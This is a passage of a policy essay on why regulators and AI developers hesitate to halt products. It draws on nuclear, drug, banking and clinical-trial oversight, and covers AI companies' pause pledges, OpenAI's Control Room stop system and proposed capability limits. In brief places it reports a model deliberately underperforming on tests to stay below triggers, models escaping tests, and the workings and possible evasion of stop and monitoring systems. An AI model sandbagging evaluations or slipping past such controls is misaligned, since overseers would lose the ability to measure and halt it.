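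FDA officials objected that the data contained mistakes and disputed that deadlines had made approvals less safe. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction the same year but stood by their main conclusion. The original figure is therefore unreliable, and the deadlines may not explain the safety problems, because difficult drugs take longer to review and may be riskier anyway. Still, the bunching suggests that the deadline influenced the officials, whether or not it harmed patients.

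Helen Toner expects a similar problem with AI. In Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she says companies have such strong reasons to launch quickly that any test or approval required before a release could be rushed. She would prefer officials to assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every three months, whether or not a launch is near.

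### Stopping a running operation and refusing a new one

The threshold model helps to explain why the same official might be too strict with new products and too lenient with existing ones. The cautious official in the earlier example lost only 0.1 by blocking a product, but 10 if an approved product did serious harm. The official loses more by stopping a product already in use, because customers complain at once and the official may have to admit a past mistake. Suppose this raises the loss from halting to 2, and that the product has a 2% chance of causing serious harm each month. The official is blamed only for harm that occurs before they leave the job.

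| | Cost to the official of halting | Official leaving in six months (expected loss from not halting: 1.1) | Official leaving in two years (expected loss from not halting: 3.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 0.1 | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Product already in use | 2 | Lets it continue | Stops it |

Both officials refuse the new product, but the one who is about to leave lets the existing product continue and passes the problem to a successor. A government facing an election has a similarly short horizon, which may be why it tends to leave failing banks open until after the vote. Leaver found that electricity regulators with longer terms reviewed prices more often, which also suggests that officials with short horizons put off action.

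Some extra reluctance to stop an existing product is justified. People may have come to depend on it, and months of safe use are evidence that it is safe. That evidence is weaker when the danger builds up unseen, as the corrosion did at Davis-Besse, or when people keep finding new uses for a product, as they do with AI models.

The FDA shows how the two kinds of decision can differ within one agency. In 2004, shortly after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, an FDA safety officer, David Graham, told a Senate committee that the officials who had approved a drug also decided what to do if doubts arose later, and that they tended to deny there was a problem. He also said the agency wanted near certainty that a drug was dangerous before it would act. A company has to prove that a new drug works, but Graham thought that once the drug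 was on sale, the burden of proof shifted to those who doubted its safety. The FDA rejected his account, and he was a frustrated dissenter, but he described the same conflict of interest that Boot and Thakor modelled.

Similarly, companies needed the NRC's permission to build a reactor, but Davis-Besse could keep running until the NRC stopped it. In 2012 the NRC allowed a company to start building new reactors for the first time since 1978. Most of that gap reflects a lack of demand, so it isn't good evidence that the agency was too strict with new plants.

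In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, only days after the company released Fable 5. The government had discovered that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described the order as unprecedented. Anthropic called it "disproportionate" and warned that the same approach could halt every developer's new models.

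Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, and criticises the government for repeatedly changing its mind. The restrictions show that officials don't always hesitate to stop a running product. However, the people who lost access were foreigners, who can't vote in American elections, and the products had been available for only a few days. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the government over military uses of its models before the restrictions were imposed. Withdrawing a popular model from millions of American voters would probably be much harder.

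Voters could also make officials stricter. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes an expert who said after the November 2026 midterm elections that voters were "unhappy about AI". If halting a model became popular, a politician might want to do it before an election, whereas they would not want to close a bank then.

### Officials who later work for the industry

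Officials often move to the companies they oversee, and many people assume this makes them lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) compares how federal and state supervisors judged the same American banks under the same rules, as the two took turns examining them on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

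This is close to a clean test of the effect of structure, because the banks couldn't choose who examined them next. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the revolving door explained the state supervisors' leniency. Those supervisors seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An oversight office in a region or country that depends heavily on its AI industry might likewise be lenient, even if none of its staff wanted a job in that industry.

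*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2015) provides a more direct test of whether lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission go easy on defendants to please future employers. It followed the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 cases of misleading accounts. If they were lenient for this reason, those who later joined private law firms should have had weaker results. On average their results were stronger, judged by the damages they won, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether they named the chief executive as a defendant. Private firms presumably want to hire lawyers who win. The study also found some signs of leniency, notably among lawyers based in Washington.

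AI officials can also impress a future employer by being good at their jobs, but being good at testing does not require a willingness to halt a release. A lawyer shows skill by winning a case against a company, whereas an AI evaluator can show it by finding a flaw that nobody else noticed and leaving the release decision to someone else. The revolving door may therefore improve an office's tests without making the office more willing to act on the results.

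The rewards for officials who join an AI developer are also much larger than a government lawyer could usually expect, because shares in a developer can be worth so much. No study has yet compared how AI officials who later joined a developer judged its models with how other officials judged them.

Staff already move in both directions between AI labs and public oversight bodies. Paul Christiano worked at the US government's AI testing office before joining OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to lead its research. A public office that refused to hire people from the labs would struggle to understand the models. It could instead hire them but keep them out of decisions about their former employers for a year or two, and give the final decision to officials who don't expect to work in AI afterwards.

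### What AI offices could order in December 2026

Most AI offices had little or no power to halt a model.

| | Before release | After release | Internal use and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general power to block; voluntary federal review 30 days before release | No general power; one order restricting foreign access in June 2026 | No general power |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute tests by agreement and can't block | Institute has no power to withdraw a model | Institute has no power to intervene |
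| European Union | Developers need no licence, but must meet legal duties | Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Depends on how courts and officials interpret the law |

The European Commission, which acts through its AI Office, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' sales, so a fine alone might not deter a company from an important launch. A recall would cost far more, but the Commission would usually have to impose it on a model already in use. Nuclear and bank supervisors have tended to delay decisions of this kind.

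The law is least clear about internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release, and some explicitly covered internal use. Where the text is not explicit, officials have weaker authority, because a developer could challenge their interpretation in court while its researchers went on using the model. Regulators of dangerous pathogens, chemicals and pesticides often control who may handle a substance long before anyone can sell it, so a clear rule for internal use would not be unusual.

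In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created the voluntary 30-day review. According to Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*, a fuller version was still pending that summer and was expected to cover only the most advanced systems. Because developers can decline to take part, officials have a reason to make the review quick and easy. The government's order to Anthropic shows that it could sometimes use other powers in an emergency. But Lawfare argued that Congress must set standards and a proper procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off. Without them, companies can't predict which risks will lead to a halt, and there is no standard for judging an official who prefers to do nothing.

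### Dual mandates and dependence on developers

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), partly because critics thought the two tasks conflicted. Having both tasks can make officials lenient because every halt slows the industry they are supposed to build up.

The split didn't remove the conflict entirely. By 2001, one of the NRC's performance goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plant owners, and its inspector general thought this had influenced the Davis-Besse decision. Companies also pay for most of the NRC's work. In 2004, licence holders' fees covered $546 million of its $626 million budget, according to GAO. Owners must pay the fees, so they can't withhold them to punish a strict regulator, but they can complain to Congress about what they get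 for their money.

AI offices depend on public money instead, but some have a dual mandate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. When the department renamed the centre in 2025, it also asked the centre to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a ministry that wants AI to speed up economic growth. The European Commission also wants to build up Europe's AI industry, but most of the leading developers are American. That may make it easier for the Commission to be strict with them, although its officials might then be too quick to halt a foreign company's model.

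Governments are also eager customers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, who found "conflicting impulses" in a presidential memorandum on AI and national security: the government wants to adopt as much commercial AI as possible, but fears that developers could restrict how it uses their products. A government that relies on a model for its own work has more to lose by halting it. Captain Compliance reports that an official from the Department of Homeland Security said of the developers, "We're not trying to slow them down", at a security conference in August, after their models had escaped from tests.

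Access is a more immediate problem for an office that tests models by agreement. Like other outside reviewers, it has a reason to be gentle if it wants to see the next model. Refusing a government test might hurt a developer by alarming customers and politicians, but the office would usually lose more, because it exists to test the newest models. Legal powers to demand information would largely remove this pressure, though they would not guarantee honest answers, as FirstEnergy's letters to the NRC showed.

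### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, shortly before the government's order, Dario Amodei called for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that this went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but only at companies that earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Regulators would look at risks from biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development.

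On 30 November, Amodei extended the idea to training. His plan, described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), would require companies to assess the risks of internal training and use. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked when a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

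Official delay is least likely to affect the waiting period, because the period starts automatically. A qualified agency could extend it, but would have to act while the company complained about idle researchers. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself, with an exception for safety work. That is much shorter than the period it wants for the whole industry, though a company acting alone has rivals that don't wait.

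The power to block training would be harder to use. Stopping a large training run partway could waste months of work and a great deal of money. That loss would be obvious, while the danger would often be a forecast about an unfinished model. An official who had to prove the danger would be in much the same position as the NRC's staff in November 2001. If the law instead made the developer show in advance that its safeguards were good enough, the official would only have to refuse permission. The same rule could apply at fixed points during training, so that each new stage needed approval.

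Toner's regular assessments would avoid the pressure of a launch date and would cover unreleased models. But a halt would usually interrupt work already under way. The assessments might therefore produce better evidence than a check before release but lead to slower decisions, unless a developer that failed an assessment automatically lost permission to continue.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but ignored how to align the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also reports his warning that the largest developers would end up writing the rules and shutting out competitors. The size limits in the June proposal would spare companies like his the direct costs of regulation, but wouldn't protect them from rules that favoured established firms. His point about officials is good, and their incentives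 would need as much attention as their legal powers. A law could, for example, give them fixed terms that don't end with an election and assign decisions about withdrawing a model to people who didn't approve it. It could also require them to promptly publish their reasons for letting a model continue, which the NRC failed to do for more than a year after Davis-Besse.

Others thought the plan was too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said AI too powerful for people to control should be banned, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Donald Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, InfoCom reports. Stanton expects the debate in Congress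 to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they could still face opposition from the White House.

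## Whether rules for halting fixed in advance are kept

A developer can commit to some halts before a model exists, without waiting for Congress. It does this through a precommitment, a promise to halt if a stated condition is met. People can agree on the condition fairly calmly at that stage because no customers are waiting for the model and nobody has spent a year building it.

A fixed rule also changes what a reviewer risks. In the threshold model's first case, the employee had 1 to lose from a halt and an average of 3 to lose from a disaster, which gave a halting threshold of 33%. Suppose a model stops automatically when it fails a test, and continues only if the employee signs an exception. Colleagues now blame the rule for the halt, so the employee loses perhaps 0.1 from it. An employee who signs is certain to be blamed for a disaster, which raises that loss to 10. The threshold falls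 to 1%, about the same as society's. The burden of proof also shifts to whoever wants to proceed, who must now persuade someone to sign.

A rule for halting that is fixed in advance can fail because its trigger doesn't track the danger, or because staff learn to improve the measurement without making anything safer. The people it binds also have a reason to rewrite it when it threatens something valuable. Banks and medical researchers have decades of experience with all of these problems.

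### What supervisors must do as a bank's capital falls

In the 1980s, American supervisors let insolvent savings institutions stay open, which added greatly to the eventual cost of closing them. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires supervisors to take set actions as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything.

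| Category | Main capital measure | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Supervisor must also take stronger action, such as making the bank sell shares or replace managers |
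| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Supervisor must normally close the bank within 90 days |

Supervisors can postpone closing a bank if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees and they record why another course would work better. They must reconsider that decision every 90 days.

The law seems to have made banks more careful at first. In *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, Aggarwal and Jacques (2001) found that banks raised their capital ratios without taking on more credit risk to compensate. Other capital rules changed at about the same time, so the law may not be the only cause.

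The law performed much worse in the financial crisis. GAO concluded in 2011 that it had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed still cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as losses at failed banks that had never gone through the process. Falling capital is a late warning, because a bank may not record a loss until long after it has made the bad loan. GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers that would force them to act earlier.

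Supervisors could also help a bank avoid the trigger. The US Treasury's inspector general found that an official had allowed the Californian lender IndyMac to count $18 million it received in May 2008 as if it had arrived by the end of March. Without the money, IndyMac would have lost its "well capitalised" status. It failed in July, costing the FDIC more than $10 billion. The rule had left the official little discretion over the consequences of a low capital ratio, so the official was lenient about what counted towards the ratio instead.

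Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in 2023, because its capital ratios left out losses on bonds it meant to hold to maturity. Rising interest rates had cut the value of those bonds by about $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's equity.

AI developers can face the same problem even if no staff member cheats. GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in some of OpenAI's tests, so a model might keep itself below a capability trigger.

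### When a clinical trial stops early

Large trials of treatments for serious diseases usually have an independent monitoring board, made up mainly of doctors and statisticians. The board compares the patient groups during the trial, and the researchers treating the patients normally can't see the comparison.

A board that checks a trial's results often enough will sometimes see an impressive difference by luck. If a drug does nothing, one check at the usual standard has a 5% chance of suggesting that it has an effect. Five evenly spaced checks raise that chance to about 14%. In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a limit that keeps the total at 5% by requiring very strong evidence at early checks.

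The following table applies their limit to a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group, where 15% of the placebo group die. Stopping is justified only if the probability of seeing such a large difference by chance is no higher than the figure in the third column.

| Check | Patients per group | Largest probability allowed | Deaths on placebo | Most deaths on the drug that would justify stopping |
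|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0005% | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.13% | 60 | 31 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.84% | 90 | 59 |
| 4 | 800 | 2.3% | 120 | 89 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 4.1% | 150 | 118 |

Suppose 40 patients on the drug have died by the second check, compared with 60 on the placebo. Luck would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so an impatient company might declare success, but the limit requires the trial to continue.

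Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping a trial when the treatment seems to be doing harm. In April 1989 a board recommended stopping two drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested whether preventing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. Doctors already prescribed the drugs widely for this purpose. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The halt went ahead, but the trial's sponsor was a US government health institute with no sales to lose.

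A clinical trial's monitoring board usually only makes recommendations, which the sponsor can reject. The board can advise continuing even after results cross the stopping limit, because statisticians generally treat the limit as a guideline. But a company that ignored a warning about harm would have to justify itself to ethics committees and the drug regulator, and the regulator could stop the trial. An AI company's executives can reject their safety group's advice without having to answer to anyone with comparable powers, at least in the United States and Britain.

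AI developers could copy the statistical part of this system more easily than the institutional part. A developer could decide in advance how many times staff may run a test and how they will combine the results, to avoid the bias from rerunning only failed tests.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the best-known precommitment in AI. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter requirements at each level. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that if a model reached level 3 and Anthropic couldn't immediately protect it properly, the company had to find a temporary solution, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release.

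This policy was tested in February 2025, when safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". The episode shows he was willing to wait for evidence at an awkward moment, but because the tests eased the concern, he never had to decide whether to hold the model back for months.

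Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy by then contained capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The only place readers could learn that the promise had been removed was a marked-up PDF linked on the company's page of past policy versions.

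On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan told TIME that halting unilaterally would help nobody while rivals pushed ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving safety.

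Chris Painter of METR had some sympathy with this reasoning but worried about losing a fixed threshold for halting. He told TIME that danger could now build up gradually, with no single moment that alerted people to it. Something similar happened at NASA before the Challenger launch, when engineers kept accepting slightly worse damage. A lab can accurately report each small increase in danger without having to halt.

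The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own lead is significant, and it has a commercial reason to think that its rivals are close behind. The original pledge was informative because it had no such condition. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, so if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on rivals, it could have said so then.

Yet Anthropic kept pausing after it withdrew the pledge. It held back Mythos from the public until June, and in November it delayed its next training run when several rivals had strong models. Voluntary pauses became more common after February, when the newsletter Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. But the withdrawal did end a promise that outsiders could have held the company to. Amodei still makes a looser promise in his second essay, where he writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that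 nobody could build AI safely, though he names no test result that would persuade him of this.

### Safety cases and automatic stops at OpenAI

OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was revising its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It described the changes as stricter, and the measures it announced alongside them were stricter too. But a company that revises a threshold just as its models reach it knows which models the revision will affect, and could set the new threshold to suit them. OpenAI could address that concern by publishing how the old and new rules would each have applied to Astra.

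A requirement for safety cases puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, where it has a long history. However, a safety case does not itself trigger a halt, because someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable and to whom. A reviewer under pressure could approve a weak case without the company breaking its own procedure.

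OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. For that stage, they recommended that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set limits that block further training. They also recommended storing records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter, which would make it harder to hide later that a rule had been broken.

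In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop its research workloads within 35 seconds. According to the Russian news site The Insider, every research job has its own identifier, and the software running a model needs permission from Control Room before it produces output. If someone has stopped the job, permission is denied. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software can rely on a recent permission for a short time before checking again. Any job in which the model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

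Control Room's most unusual feature is that if it crashes or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models stop until it works again. In most organisations, work continues after a safety system breaks until somebody notices. At OpenAI, nobody has to make the unpopular decision to halt, because work can't continue without permission. The model monitoring each frontier training run can also order a stop and, unlike an employee, has no shares or career that stopping could harm.

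IT之家 reports that Control Room's stop mechanism is built into shared infrastructure rather than into each experiment, so a research team can't escape it by not building a switch. But a system like this will sometimes block harmless work, and frustrated researchers may look for ways around it. OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside the system. People can also restart whatever the system has stopped. Control Room is therefore useful for the first few minutes of a halt, but executives still decide whether the halt lasts for months. It covers research, so it can't block a launch.

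### A 14-day wait before models help build their successors

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

The trigger is much simpler than a capability threshold because it is based on a count of days. Staff still have to decide whether a model advances the frontier, when its training ended, and whether a project aims at capability or safety. The last criterion seems the easiest to interpret loosely, because a better way to train honest models may also produce more capable ones.

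The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540. The real delay would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. That model may already help them a great deal, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

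Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic says it may lengthen its 14-day wait and presents its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Experiments are easier to adopt, but also easier to abandon. If Anthropic keeps to the 14 days when a rival is catching up, that will be some evidence that it would keep to a longer wait.

### Pachocki's common limits

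Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that all developers commit not to make their models more capable than an agreed level until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, which could outpace work on monitoring.

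Shared limits would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because every company would stop at the same point. They would work only if the companies could check one another's compliance, so the choice of measurement is very important.

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

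perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For example, a model that gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

A perplexity score is harder to argue about than a reviewer's impression, but Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. Developers test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach the lowest possible score, a small improvement may reflect a large gain in ability. Training a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stop lowering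 perplexity just short of the limit and keep improving the model in ways the limit doesn't measure, which is one reason Pachocki wants other measurements too.

The proposal is still far from being a rule. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki suggested a successor to today's methods of monitoring models' reasoning as one possible milestone, but he set no first limit and didn't say who would verify that a company had met the conditions. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, but the figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

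Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea eight days later. InfoCom reports that they want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a limit, and that they want to adjust the limits as confidence in safety methods grows. Some adjustment is sensible, since the first limits will probably be wrong. But if the developers decide when confidence has grown, they may keep each limit only until it starts to cost them money.

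### Who can change each rule

| Rule | Who can change or waive it | How quickly | Whether outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank-capital triggers | Congress can change the duty to act; supervisors can adjust most ratios and postpone a closure | Usually months or years to change; days to postpone | Yes for changes; often only later for a postponement |
| Trial stopping limits | The sponsor can reject the board's advice | Days | Regulators and ethics committees usually would |
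| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic, with its board's approval under the 2024 version | As soon as the board agrees | Yes, though they may have to compare versions |
| OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews | OpenAI's leadership | Potentially the same day | Material changes to the governance framework, within 30 days; probably not a single exception |
| Control Room | OpenAI | Potentially the same day | Probably not, unless an outside assessor noticed |
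| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Potentially the same day | Only if Anthropic or an outside assessor told them |
| Common limits | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The main difference between the bank rule in the first row and the rules at AI companies is that Congress, which doesn't own a bank, controls the bank rule. A bank in trouble can lobby or make its figures look better, but it can't repeal the trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Every AI rule now in force on this list depends on the continued consent of the company it binds.

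Changing a rule may still embarrass a company if outsiders find out. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request removals just because a finding is unfavourable.

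Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher mentioned that an executive had waived a safety case, but Apollo had no documents showing this and OpenAI would not confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

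California's SB 53 gives written promises some legal force. A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company that broke its framework would therefore be breaking the law, but one that weakened the framework first and published its reasons within 30 days might not be. The law may also discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break.

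Companies have kept the option of changing their rules for halting. In December 2025 METR compared the twelve safety policies that developers had published. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but all twelve explained how the company would update the policy.

A developer could make its promises more credible, and still be able to correct mistakes in them, by putting stricter rules into effect immediately but looser ones only, say, 90 days after publication. It then couldn't relax a rule to launch a model the following week, and an outside assessor could publish an opinion during the wait. Companies would probably want an exception for emergencies, which they would have to define narrowly enough to exclude a rival's launch.

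Amodei now argues that voluntary rules are not enough, because one company that ignores them could endanger the public. In June 2025 he warned in the New York Times that companies' incentive to be open might change as their models became more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Under his November plan, a qualified government agency would set the capability thresholds. Developers could no longer rewrite those thresholds themselves, but an official might still help them with the measurements, as IndyMac's supervisor did for the bank.
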